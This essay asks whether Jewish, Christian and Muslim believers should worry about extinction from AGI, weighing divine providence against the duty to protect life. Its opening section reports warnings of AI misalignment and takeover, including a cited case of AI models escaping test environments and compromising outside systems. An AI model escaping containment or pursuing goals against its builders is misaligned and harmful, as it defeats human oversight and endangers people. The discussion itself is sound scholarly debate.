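# Should religious believers worry about extinction from artificial general intelligence? Divine providence, trust and the duty of care

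## The question and the argument that believers need not worry

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Jewish and Christian writers have discussed whether religious believers should worry about extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question combines a new dispute about technology with a much older one about how people who trust God should behave in danger. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers use a stricter definition, such as the one in The JC's *When machines outsmart humans*, where AGI is an agent that can learn as humans do and pursue any objective.

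An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes, for instance, a future in which people survive under a tyranny they can never overthrow. It matters here because a believer may be certain that God will preserve the human race and still have no assurance about the condition it will be in.

### Who warns of extinction, and on what grounds

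On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the Center kept the statement short in the hope of making this easier.

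By the autumn of 2026 some of the warnings included dates and percentages. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, saying that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November another safety researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, posted a warning to his loved ones on X. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns*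 (2026) gives his estimate in its headline, though "risk to humanity" could mean extinction or something less.

Other public appeals are easy to mistake for predictions of extinction. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Their letter followed cases in which AI models had got out of test environments and compromised outside systems. Signing it did not commit anyone to a view about human extinction.

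The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) sets out several grounds for the warnings for lay readers. People might use AI to design a pathogen and spread it in many places at once. AI systems might help to start a nuclear war, although researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that the safeguards in nuclear command systems prevent this at present. An AI system might also act against the wishes of the people who built it, which researchers call misalignment. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a very capable machine whose only task is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including human beings, into paperclips. The machine could do this without malice if it had a badly specified goal and enough power to carry it out.

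Critics dispute the last step. The Information Age writer thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, since a factory needs permits and opponents can go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Los Angeles Times that the scenarios are "sci-fi". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, blames the recent security incidents on poor engineering. *Could AI really kill us all?*, Business Today's summary of an MIT Technology Review analysis, gives a fair picture of the disagreement. It describes the routes to serious harm as credible and the step from there to extinction as highly uncertain. Hubinger's 10 per cent is an informed person's judgement, since there are no past cases from which to derive it, and other informed people judge differently.

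Believers may have another reason for suspicion, because some talk about AI sounds like a rival religion. Molhoek and Peters (2024), in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the theologian William Grassie, who calls the movement that awaits the "Singularity", the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the human era ends, "a kind of secular religion" with its own end times and messiah. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the risks seriously but warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* against thinking about them in a "quasi-religious way". The resemblance is real, but it tells us little about whether a machine could kill people. Molhoek and Peters, also theologians, report Grassie's scepticism and then observe that experts now see an AI takeover as realistic, though it sounded like fantasy thirty years ago.

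### Providence and the two commands

Providence is God's care for and government of the world, including what happens through ordinary causes. A believer who recovers from pneumonia may thank God for the recovery and the doctor for the antibiotics without contradiction. Jews call providence *hashgacha*. According to an essay in Jewish World Review, Rabbi Yisrael Meir HaKohen, known as the Chafetz Chaim, held early in the last century that modern inventions serve above all as metaphors that can strengthen a person's faith in God's *hashgacha*. Theologians disagree about how closely God directs events and how much he leaves to human choice.

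Judaism, Christianity and Islam all command trust in the God who governs in this way. Jews and Christians read in Proverbs 3:5 that they should trust in the Lord with all their heart. In Matthew 6, Jesus tells his disciples not to be anxious about tomorrow. Muslims read in Qur'an 65:3 that God is sufficient for whoever relies on him. The Hebrew word for this trust is *bitachon*, and the Arabic word is *tawakkul*.

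All three religions also command their followers to protect life. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. The rabbis of the Talmud ruled in tractate Yoma that saving a life overrides the Sabbath, even when the danger is uncertain. In the Christian parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger and pays for his care. According to Qur'an 5:32, whoever saves one life is like someone who has saved all humankind.

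People usually notice no strain between the commands to trust God and to guard life. The strain appears when a danger is large, uncertain and mostly outside the believer's control. Trusting God then seems to mean leaving the outcome to him, while guarding life seems to mean acting as if the outcome depended on oneself. Taking a precaution, such as building a parapet, allows for the possibility that God will let somebody fall.

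### What "should I worry?" asks

"Worry" can mean anxiety, which is distress about a danger, or concern, which is the judgement that the danger is real, with readiness to act on it. A father who checks the straps on his child's car seat before every journey shows concern but may feel no anxiety. Distinguishing the two meanings divides "should I worry?" into four questions, and a believer's answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

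The probability of extinction from AGI is largely a question about machines, companies and governments. *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?*, an opinion piece in The Forward, contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone eventually unless governments regulate it severely, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" because every specific scenario is unlikely. Neither man's reasoning, as described there, involves God. Anyone who thinks faith should lower the estimated risk has to explain how.

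The probability of extinction does not settle whether trust in God permits distress. The people Jesus told not to be anxious had good reason to fear for their food and clothing. A believer could therefore accept Hubinger's figure and still hold that dread is a failure of faith, while another could think the danger remote and see nothing sinful in losing sleep over it.

Whether believers must do anything is a separate question. A person can have a duty to act against an improbable danger, like the builder who must put a parapet on a roof, and no duty to act against a probable one that nobody can affect. Rishonim Podcast's *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)* raises the hard version of the question, which is whether a conscientious Jew has to avoid adding a minuscule and uncertain amount of risk, for example by using or building these systems.

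Anyone who answers yes must still decide what to do. The options include prayer, stricter obedience to God's commandments, technical research and political pressure. The Forward's writer emphasizes character, claiming that humanity would have little to worry about if AI scientists had a religious mindset. VINnews' *The Netziv’s Warning About ChatGPT and AI’s Future* (2026), an article for Orthodox Jewish readers, offers Jacob as the model for facing an existential threat. In Genesis 32 Jacob learns that his brother Esau is coming to meet him with four hundred men. On the traditional rabbinic reading, he sends gifts, prays and prepares for battle, so he evidently does not think that prayer excuses him from taking practical steps.

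Writers often answer several of these questions with one reassurance. In a 2023 opinion piece for Fox News, Taylor Barkley told Christians that they need not join "this frenzy of worry". One reason he gave was that human-level AI would remain elusive for a while, which is a claim about probability that depends on how AI progresses. The other was that God's supremacy is "the ultimate comfort" whatever happens. That would hold even if AGI arrived tomorrow, but it addresses distress and leaves open whether anyone should take precautions.

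### The argument from providence

According to the argument from providence, believers need not worry about extinction because God governs history and will not let humanity be destroyed.

(1) God governs all that happens.

(2) God will not let anything destroy humanity.

(3) So AI will not destroy humanity.

(4) Trust, prayer and obedience are the proper answer to whatever danger remains.

(5) So believers need not worry or take precautions.

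Lines (3) and (5) are conclusions, and the other three are assumptions. Christians who accept (2) still expect God himself to bring the present world to an end, but they deny that anything else will do so first.

Dan Wells argues much of this from the New Testament in *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE. He starts from Luke 21:9, where Jesus tells the disciples not to be frightened by wars and uprisings, because the end will not come right away. He adds Paul's teaching in Ephesians 1 that Christ sits above every power, and in 1 Corinthians 15 that the end comes when Christ hands the kingdom to the Father. Wells concludes that the world will end only when God determines, so nobody need fear "an accidental apocalypse through mismanaged AI".

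Wells's argument depends heavily on the word "accidental." If the end comes only when God determines, then no company can cause it without God's permission. But that leaves open whether God might use or permit a machine as the means. Believers commonly hold that God acts through secondary causes, meaning creatures and natural processes, such as a doctor who heals, and an ill-made machine might be another. To rule this out, Wells needs a claim about how the end will come as well as when. He takes it from the passages in which Christ returns in glory, so his case depends on whether he reads them correctly.

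The same gap separates (1) from (2) for anybody, Christian or not. Under premise (1), God governs whatever happens, whether humanity survives or perishes. In Genesis God sends a flood that spares a single household, and in the Qur'an he destroys whole peoples, among them ʿAd and Thamud. A believer can therefore fully accept (1) and reject (2), holding that God has power over human extinction but has never undertaken to prevent it. Premise (2) needs separate support, either a promise in scripture or an inference from God's goodness and purposes. *The creeping dangers of AI*, an article in JNS, takes the second approach, borrowing the counsel of the Hasidic masters: "have faith and trust; the course of world development is for the good." That claim is broader than (2), since it covers the direction of history as well as the survival of the species, and so it is harder to reconcile with the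 disasters in history.

One can also accept (2) and reject (5), as Wells himself does. He calls blind optimism a bad strategy and wants safeguards built into AI systems because human beings are sinful and turn their tools to destructive ends. He rightly sees no conflict between this and his confidence about the end. Even if humanity is guaranteed not to go extinct, a pandemic could still kill a billion people, and the precautions against that would be much the same as those against extinction.

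Even a guaranteed outcome may depend on what people do. In Acts 27, during a storm at sea, Paul announces that an angel has promised him that everyone aboard his ship will survive. He is certain of the promise, but when the sailors try to escape in the lifeboat, he warns the centurion that the soldiers cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers then cut the boat loose.

Premise (4) raises a different difficulty. If obedience means obeying all of God's commands, it includes the command to guard life, so (4) requires precautions, which are unnecessary according to (5). The inference works only if "obedience" has a narrower meaning, such as worship and ritual or personal morality. Defenders of the argument would have to justify that restriction.

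None of the three writers who come closest to the argument defends all of (5). The JNS writer asks Jews to keep their own agency and judgement while trusting God. Barkley goes furthest, since he mentions governments' calls for regulation alongside the panic, but he too endorses "godly wisdom and discernment" in the use of AI. All three make the claim about anxiety, which is much easier to defend than the claim about precautions.

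The rival is the argument from duty, which is shorter:

(D1) God commands people to protect life against credible dangers.

(D2) Extinction from AI is a credible danger to life.

(D3) So believers must take it seriously and act against it.

Someone who holds the argument from duty can accept (1) in full. Molhoek and Peters, writing as Christian theologians, conclude that AI's hopes and hazards give human beings a responsibility to decide well now. The two arguments conflict at D2, because a person who is certain of (3) will not regard extinction from AI as credible. That person could still accept a weaker D2 about mass death short of extinction, and D1 would then still require action. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of (5) has to show either that AI does not threaten lives on a large scale or that God has relieved believers of the duty to protect them.

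## What divine providence means and what it leaves for human beings to do

Someone might try to reach (5) straight from (1), without relying on any promise that humanity will survive. If God governs everything, then whatever he has settled will happen no matter what people do, so precautions are pointless. Greek philosophers knew this reasoning before Christianity existed and called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing.

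### The lazy argument and its answer

Cicero set the argument out in 44 BC in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum website prints in Latin and English. It runs as follows:

(a) If fate has it that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.

(b) If fate has it that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.

(c) Fate has it one way or the other.

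(d) So there is no point in calling a doctor.

If human survival replaces recovery and AI safety research replaces the doctor, the same four lines become an argument against doing anything about AGI.

Critics aimed the argument at the Stoics, who believed that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, identified fate with providence and with Jupiter, according to *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, Plutarch's attack on Stoic inconsistencies. Chrysippus therefore faced much the same question as a believer who accepts premise (1).

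He answered by distinguishing simple events from complex ones. Socrates' death is a simple event if he is fated to die on a certain day and will die then whatever he does. A complex event includes other events. Laius cannot be fated to have a son "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Recovery through treatment is also complex, so the doctor's visit is fated along with the recovery. Line (a) is therefore false, because the fact that you will recover does not imply that you would have recovered without the doctor.

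Cicero also points out that the argument does not depend on fate, since one can replace "fate has it" with "it has been true from all eternity" and reach the same conclusion. If the argument were sound, it would apply to anyone who thinks there are truths about the future, including an atheist.

Chrysippus had shown that the doctor's visit is useful. It is harder to say whether the patient is free to call the doctor. Carneades, a Greek opponent of the Stoics, thought the lazy argument careless and replaced it with a better one. If earlier causes produce everything, he argued, then everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had compared a person to a roller, which needs a push but rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, events prompt our choices, but the choices come from our own nature. Cicero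 thought this attempt at compromise ended up supporting necessity. The theologians discussed below agree with Chrysippus about the doctor and differ mainly over how to answer Carneades.

Origen brought the reply into Christian theology in the third century, in *Against Celsus*. Celsus, a pagan critic, had argued that if Jesus foretold his betrayal as a god, the betrayal had to happen, and so a god had turned his own table companion into a traitor. Origen answered that the future event gives rise to the prediction, not the reverse, and that Judas could have shown mercy. He then repeated the lazy argument, that calling a doctor is pointless if your recovery or death is already decreed, beside a parody: if it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman, so sleeping with one is pointless. Nobody accepts the parody, and the argument about the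 doctor has the same form.

Jewish and Muslim sources contain versions of the same exchange. *Who Heals the Sick* (2019) retells a midrash, a rabbinic story, in which a sick man asks Rabbi Ishmael and Rabbi Akiva for a cure and, when they give him one, rebukes them for interfering with an illness God sent. The man is a farmer, so the rabbis ask why he interferes with God's vineyard. He replies that nothing would grow if he did not plough and prune, and they tell him that the body is like the vine and the doctor like the farmer. The man objects that medicine is impious, whereas the lazy argument implies that it is useless, but the rabbis' answer works against both. It also applies to anyone who locks the front door at night but regards precautions against AI as a lack of faith.

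In a hadith (a report about the Prophet Muhammad) that both al-Bukhari and Muslim include in their collections, his companions ask whether they should rely on what God has written for them and give up good deeds. He tells them to keep acting, since each person will find an easy path to what he was created for. Al-Tirmidhi records another hadith, which some later scholars judge weakly attested, in which someone asks whether medicines and precautions can turn back anything God has decreed. The Prophet answers that they are part of God's decree. Chrysippus gave almost the same reply, and the caliph Umar reasoned in the same way when he turned back from a plague.

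### Aquinas and Calvin

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican, makes room for human action within providence in question 22 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*. He distinguishes God's plan for directing things to their ends from the carrying out of that plan. God plans everything directly, down to the smallest detail, but carries out the plan through secondary causes. Aquinas says that God does not need their help but uses them out of abundant goodness, to give creatures the dignity of being causes themselves.

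Aquinas also denies that providence makes everything necessary. He holds that God has prepared necessary causes for some effects and contingent causes, which might have acted otherwise, for others. A free human choice is a contingent cause, and God wills that it produce its effect contingently. This is Aquinas's answer to the problem Carneades raised, and critics have long doubted that it succeeds, since whatever God wills still certainly happens. But it rules out the lazy argument, because if God has willed an effect through a cause, removing the cause is no way to obtain the effect.

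On this view, human beings can therefore truly cause their own extinction, if God permits it. Aquinas thinks that God does permit great evils for the sake of the whole, and he remarks in the same question that martyrs could not show patience if tyrants did not persecute them. Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* starts from Aquinas and treats extinction through our own actions as a serious moral matter. It concentrates on cases where no other intelligence replaces us, so it leaves aside some of the scenarios people fear from AGI.

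Aquinas does offer believers one assurance in question 23. He says God has fixed the exact number of people who will reach eternal happiness, so human history cannot stop before that number is complete. But only God knows the number, so the assurance would hold whether humanity lasted another million years or the last of the saved were already alive.

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Reformer, answers the lazy argument in book I, chapter 17 of the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*. He describes people who mock anyone for avoiding a road where robbers lurk or sending for a physician, because God has already fixed the hour of death. Calvin replies that the God who set the limits of our life also entrusted us with its care, warned us of dangers and supplied remedies. His opponents argue that precautions are useless if a danger will be fatal and unnecessary if it will not. Calvin responds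 that the danger may not be fatal precisely because God has given us the means to ward it off. In his view, God's decree includes our foresight, and neglect is one way God brings ruin on the negligent.

Suppose God has decreed that AGI will not destroy humanity. He may have decreed that engineers will help prevent it by testing their systems and governments by restraining the reckless, so the decree would not imply that they may stop. Nor does anybody know whether God has decreed this. In the same chapter, Calvin quotes Deuteronomy 29:29, according to which the secret things belong to God and the revealed things to us.

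Calvin also thinks that a firm belief in providence frees the believer from anxiety, because no danger can strike without God's command. But if God has decreed that human beings will destroy themselves, they will do it and bear the guilt, since Calvin holds that a murderer is guilty even when God uses him as an instrument.

Some Muslim theologians of the Ash'arite school denied that creatures cause anything. They held that fire does not burn cotton, but that God creates the burning whenever the two touch, regularly enough for us to expect it. Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, the school's most famous writer, did not draw the lazy argument's conclusion that precautions are pointless, although this view seems to give it the best possible ground, since safety measures would cause nothing either. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences* he observes that belief in God's decree does not require anyone to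 go without weapons or leave sown ground unwatered, because God has decreed that the shield should stop the arrow and that plants should follow water. A modern Jewish article, *Miracles Doctors*, similarly denies that the doctor or the medicine heals, but tells the patient to follow the doctor's instructions carefully because God prefers to work through this "natural channel".

### Molina and the open theists

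Aquinas and Calvin both hold that God's will settles what free people do. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, thought this view endangered freedom and proposed an alternative in his *Concordia* of 1588. In Molina's account, God knows everything that could happen and, given his own decision to create this world, everything that will happen. Molina placed "middle knowledge" between these two kinds of knowledge. It is God's knowledge of what every possible free creature would freely do in any possible circumstances. God uses it to decide which circumstances to bring about, and so he governs history without determining anybody's choice.

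One of Molina's proof texts is 1 Samuel 23. David, hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both. David leaves, Saul calls off his expedition, and neither thing happens. God had evidently told David what would happen if he stayed. Someone who reasoned lazily would have concluded from the same answer that escape was useless.

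On Molina's view, people could freely destroy themselves, and God would have known beforehand which circumstances would lead them to do it. If he intends humanity to survive, he can arrange different circumstances. That is a strong basis for confidence, but only if he does intend it. Middle knowledge also has limits, because God knows what free creatures would do in each situation but does not decide it. If people would misuse a certain machine in every situation in which they built it, he could prevent the harm only by keeping them from building it or by stepping in.

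Philosophers dispute whether middle knowledge is possible. According to the "grounding objection", nothing could make it true that a person who never faced a choice would have chosen a particular option. Grössl (2025), in *Providence as “Responsible Risk-Taking”*, considers the objection fatal, although he concedes that Molina's theory of foreknowledge is the only one that would give God a significant advantage in governing the world.

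Grössl writes in the tradition of open theism, a Christian movement whose members hold that future free choices do not yet exist to be known. On this view, God knows every possible future and has a plan for each, but does not know which one people will choose. Open theists often compare him to a master chess player who knows he will beat an amateur but not which moves he will need. Grössl finds this and similar comparisons insufficient because they do not explain how God could secure an outcome "such as humanity not destroying itself". To guarantee that, God would have to override somebody's freedom, for example by stopping someone about to start a third world war.

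Open theists disagree about whether God would intervene to prevent human extinction. Gregory Boyd thinks God has given freedom irrevocably, but only up to a point, and can sometimes use coercion. John Sanders thinks God could simply end his project, which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about extinction. On the stricter view, God cannot take back freedom when people misuse it, because then he would never really have given it, and William Hasker expects little special intervention. Grössl points out a problem with the more reassuring position. If God would stop the person about to kill everyone, one has to explain why he did not stop past genocides, when restraining a few people would have saved the freedom of many. I think this is a serious difficulty for anyone, open theist or not, who expects a last-minute rescue on the basis of God's goodness alone.

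Grössl himself proposes that God acts mainly through people who freely let him, so God's influence on history grows with their number and position. He believes that God may already have enough influence to guide humanity towards a good future, but he offers no evidence for this and admits that it is no guarantee. On his account, human precautions are one of the main ways God could prevent a catastrophe, and they would be lost if people did nothing. Grössl acknowledges that Catholics cannot easily adopt this position, because the First Vatican Council affirmed that God foreknows everything.

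### Maimonides

Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, reviews five opinions about providence in part III, chapter 17 of the *Guide of the Perplexed*. They range from Epicurus, for whom everything happens by chance, to the Ash'arites, for whom God wills the fall of every leaf. Maimonides' own view is that, below the heavens, God watches over individuals only in the human species, through the intellect that links human beings to God. God cares for other animals only as species. When a ship sinks, Maimonides holds, the storm may be due to chance, but the presence of particular people on board is due to God's judgement.

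In chapter 18 he concludes that providence comes in degrees. The closer people come to God in understanding and conduct, the more God protects them, while the ignorant and disobedient are in much the same position as animals. Interpreters disagree about how the protection works. Some think God intervenes, while others think a developed intellect protects people by helping them foresee danger. On the second view, providence takes the form of human foresight.

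Human beings can bring disaster on themselves in this scheme. Maimonides says in chapter 12 that most of the evils people suffer come from their own actions. His theory gives no separate assurance that humanity as a whole will be protected, because he also argues that species exist only in the mind, so any care for humanity must be care for particular people. He does expect the created world to last for ever, but when he argues for this in part II, he is asking whether God will destroy the world, not whether people could make themselves extinct.

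Maimonides did not think that trust in God makes medicine unnecessary. In his commentary on the Mishnah, he ridicules the idea that a patient who relies on medicine has abandoned God. By that reasoning, he says, a hungry man who eats bread has abandoned God.

### A dispute about prophecy and effort

People who reject the lazy argument still disagree about whether humanity could fail God by destroying itself. Peter Wyg, a Catholic priest, argued that it could in *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* (2022), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good by careful reasoning. The comments appear below the essay, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*.

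One commenter, who describes himself as not quite a Christian, argued that a prophecy of survival would not excuse idleness, because prophecies about human beings come true through what human beings do. He used his own comment as an example. While writing it, he was certain that he would finish it, and he would finish it because of his own agency.

Another commenter, a former Catholic, objected that this leaves God out. If humanity's survival were only a matter of human effort that God foresaw, God could be exactly the same in a world where everyone died. But Christians believe that God acts in history. He therefore compared a foretold success to a writer finishing a comment because someone is holding a gun to his head, rather than because he wants to. He added that Christians cannot fully accept this comparison, since they also believe that people are free.

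The former Catholic is right that a promise from God is a promise about what God will do. But he later quotes the Catholic Catechism, which teaches that God upholds creatures at every moment and enables them to act, and this weakens his comparison with a gunman. A God who gives people the power to act does not compete with their will as a gunman does. Aquinas distinguishes between God and secondary causes to make this point. The lazy argument fails either way, since even the man with a gun to his head has to write the comment.

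Wyg's more practical reply was that humanity, like an individual believer, can fail to become what God hopes for. Wyg also noted that people of profound faith look both ways before they cross the street.

### How much assurance each view gives

| View | Can human beings cause their own extinction? | How sure can a believer be that God will prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Yes, as real secondary causes, if God permits it | Sure that humanity will last until God's purpose is complete, but not when that will be |
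| Calvin | Yes, as guilty agents, if God has decreed it | Sure that nothing escapes God's will, but the decree is hidden |
| Al-Ghazali | Only in the sense that people answer for acts whose effects God creates | Sure that God's decree will stand, but the decree is hidden |
| Molina | Yes, freely | Very sure, if God intends humanity to survive |
| Open theism | Yes, freely | Not sure, though some expect God to intervene in an emergency |
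| Maimonides | Yes | Protection depends on each person's closeness to God |

Precaution is useful on all of these views. They differ in the right-hand column, and the differences don't fit the usual idea that a stronger doctrine of providence gives more security. Calvin's God controls everything and the open theists' God does not, but a Calvinist relying only on the doctrine of providence knows no more than an open theist about whether humanity will survive. The Calvinist can also be certain that extinction, if it came, would have a place in God's plan. That certainty may matter a great deal to someone who is afraid, but it is no reason to take fewer precautions.

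The lazy argument could still succeed in one case, if human survival were what Chrysippus called a simple event, which will happen whatever anyone does, like the death of Socrates on his appointed day. Survival would be such an event if God had promised to keep humanity alive even if people did nothing to protect themselves, and precautions against extinction in particular would then be unnecessary. Paul's promise to the people on his ship depended on the sailors staying aboard, whereas a defender of (5) needs a promise that doesn't depend on what people do.

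## Whether scripture promises that humanity will survive

A scriptural promise supports premise (2), that God will not let anything destroy humanity, only if it covers disasters that people cause. Jewish, Christian and Muslim texts contain several assurances about humanity's future, and how much each guarantees depends on its wording.

### The covenant with Noah

In Genesis 8:21, after the flood, God resolves never again to strike down every living creature "as I have done". He adds in the next verse that while the earth remains, seedtime and harvest, cold and heat, summer and winter, and day and night will not cease. In 9:11 God tells Noah that a flood will never again destroy the earth.

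Genesis 9:11 mentions only floods. Genesis 8:21 is broader if "as I have done" refers to how many creatures God killed, but not if it refers to how he killed them. The rabbis noticed this difficulty. In the Talmud's tractate Zevachim, the kings of the nations hear the noise when God gives the Torah and ask the prophet Balaam whether another flood is coming. Balaam says God has sworn not to send one. They ask whether he might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam says God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. In the New Testament, 2 Peter is less reassuring. It says that water destroyed the ancient world and that God is keeping the present heavens and earth for fire.

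Even on Balaam's reading, God's promise covers only his own actions. Between the two promises, in Genesis 9:5–6, God says that he will demand an account for every human life and that whoever sheds human blood will lose his own at human hands. The covenant therefore anticipates that people will kill one another, and God responds with a law. One might object that if nothing happens without God's permission, he would break his word by permitting extinction. But on that premise, he has also permitted every murder since Noah, and believers don't regard him as the murderer.

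Genesis 8:22 is the most promising text for a defender of (2). It promises that seedtime and harvest will not cease while the earth remains, and a harvest needs people to bring it in. However, the promise would not rule out Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would use up the planet as well. The Talmud also reads the verse as a list of the six seasons of the year, each two months long. On that reading, seedtime and harvest would continue even if no people were left to farm.

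In Isaiah 54:9 God recalls the narrow form of the oath, about the waters of Noah, and likewise swears not to be angry with Jerusalem. In verse 17 he adds that no weapon forged against her will succeed, which would cover human inventions. But weapons have killed a great many Jews since Isaiah, so the verse is at most a promise that the people as a whole will survive.

Isaiah 45:18 says that God did not create the earth to be a waste but formed it to be inhabited. The verse states a purpose, which people can frustrate. In the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, the school of Shammai applies the verse to a man who is half slave and half free, and so may marry neither a slave nor a free woman. They take it to give people a duty to keep the world inhabited, so they conclude that his master must free him so that he can have children.

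### Texts about the end

Christian texts about the end of history support (2) better, because they describe people who are alive to see it. In Matthew 16:18 Jesus says that the gates of Hades, the realm of the dead, will not prevail against his church, which probably means the church will never die out. In Matthew 28:20 he promises to be with his disciples until the end of the age. Paul writes in 1 Thessalonians 4 that when Christ returns, the dead will rise, and those "who are alive, who are left" will join them in the clouds. The creeds say that Christ will judge the living and the dead.

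Jews have traditionally hoped for a messianic age on this earth, and Maimonides made belief in the Messiah's coming one of his thirteen principles of faith. A Messiah needs people to redeem, so this belief also implies that some people will survive. In tractate Sanhedrin of the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rav Ketina teaches that the world will last six thousand years and then lie desolate for a thousand. The year that began in September 2026 is 5787 by the traditional Jewish count, so someone who took this teaching as a guarantee could rule out extinction by AI within the next two centuries, but would have to expect desolation from about 2240.

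The same discussion gives good reasons not to take it that way. The prophet Elijah tells one rabbi that the world will last at least eighty-five jubilees of fifty years each, a minimum that was reached in the fifth century. Another rabbi curses those who calculate the end, because people who see the date pass will decide that the Messiah is never coming. The years before he comes are also terrible, with a great famine in which men, women, children and the pious die (translation from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts).

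The rabbis also disagree about whether redemption depends on human conduct. Rav says that all the predestined dates have passed and that redemption now depends on repentance and good deeds. Rabbi Eliezer holds that Israel will not be redeemed unless it repents. Rabbi Joshua answers that if Israel does not repent, God will set up a king whose decrees are as cruel as those of Haman, who in the book of Esther plots to kill all the Jews, and Israel will then repent. In Rabbi Joshua's view, redemption is certain, but God may use a tyrant to bring it about.

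Muslims expect the Hour, when God will end the present world and raise the dead. According to Qur'an 7:187, only God knows when it will come. Hadiths in Sahih Muslim describe signs that must come first, including a false messiah, the Dajjal, and the return of Jesus. Afterwards a wind takes the souls of the believers, and the Hour falls on the wicked who remain. A Muslim who accepts these reports can infer that AI will not kill everyone before the signs appear. Qur'an 4:133 is also a warning not to take survival for granted, because God can remove humankind and bring others in its place if he wills.

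### Whether the date depends on human conduct

In *Christianity & Existential Risk*, a post for Christians interested in effective altruism, Wohlever Sánchez notes that the second coming might make a Christian doubt arguments based on the huge number of future people, but leaves the question to theologians. Wyg, the Catholic priest who thinks that humanity could destroy itself, addresses the question, relying on *When the Son of Man Didn't Come*, a book by the New Testament scholar Christopher Hays and four colleagues.

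*Was Jesus Wrong About the Eschaton?*, the book's opening chapter, by Hays, sets out an old problem. ("Eschaton" means the end of history.) In Mark 13:30 Jesus says that his own generation will not pass away before all the things he has foretold take place, apparently including his return. That generation died without seeing him return. The scholar N. T. Wright avoids the problem by arguing that Jesus was speaking of his enthronement in heaven and the fall of Jerusalem in AD 70. Hays and his colleagues think that Jesus did mean his return, but argue that biblical prophecy is often conditional. In Jeremiah 18 God says that he will withdraw a threatened disaster if a nation repents, and a promised good if it does evil. When Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the Ninevites repent and God spares the city.

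The paper finds the same pattern in the New Testament. According to 2 Peter 3:9, the Lord delays because he wants everyone to repent, and 3:12 describes believers "hastening" the day of God by living holy lives. In Acts 3, Peter urges a crowd in Jerusalem to repent so that God may send the Messiah. The paper concludes that people can bring Christ's return closer or put it off.

They do not conclude that people can prevent it. All of them affirm the creed, and Hays, in *The New Testament Tells Us Why Jesus Hasn’t Come Back*, says that 2 Peter reasserts the certainty of the final judgement. On their account, human failure prolongs history, giving people more time to repent. Extinction does not fit this pattern because it would leave nobody to repent.

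*The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge* (2016), an article in a Dominican journal, criticises a tendency to confuse the truth of a prophecy with its success. A warning may succeed by making people repent, but that does not explain how it was true. The article takes its explanation from Aquinas, who held that God can show a prophet either an event as it will happen or the outcome towards which present causes are leading. Isaiah was like a doctor giving a prognosis when he told King Hezekiah that he would die. The illness was killing the king, although God then gave him fifteen more years.

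This distinction helps test (2). Someone who relies on a promise of survival needs it to describe what will actually happen, because a prognosis can change. The article treats only the timing of Christ's return as a prognosis and the return itself as certain.

### The priest and his critic

Wyg goes further than Hays. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* he starts from Bertrand Russell's warning to the House of Lords in 1945 that a scientific society might destroy itself. Wyg argues that the church formed its doctrines when nobody could imagine humanity having the power to destroy itself, so theologians now have to reconsider what they had taken for granted. Aquinas, for example, treated a universe without human beings as an impossible supposition.

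Wyg argues mainly by analogy. God calls each person to a particular life, and a person can fail to live it. Even Augustine, who thought perseverance in faith was entirely God's gift, said that those who do not persevere are themselves at fault. Wyg sees no reason why humanity as a whole could not fail in the same way. If the date of the end depends partly on human conduct, people might bring about an extinction that God had not planned. He asks what grounds believers have for presuming that Christ would return just in time for humanity and creation to end together.

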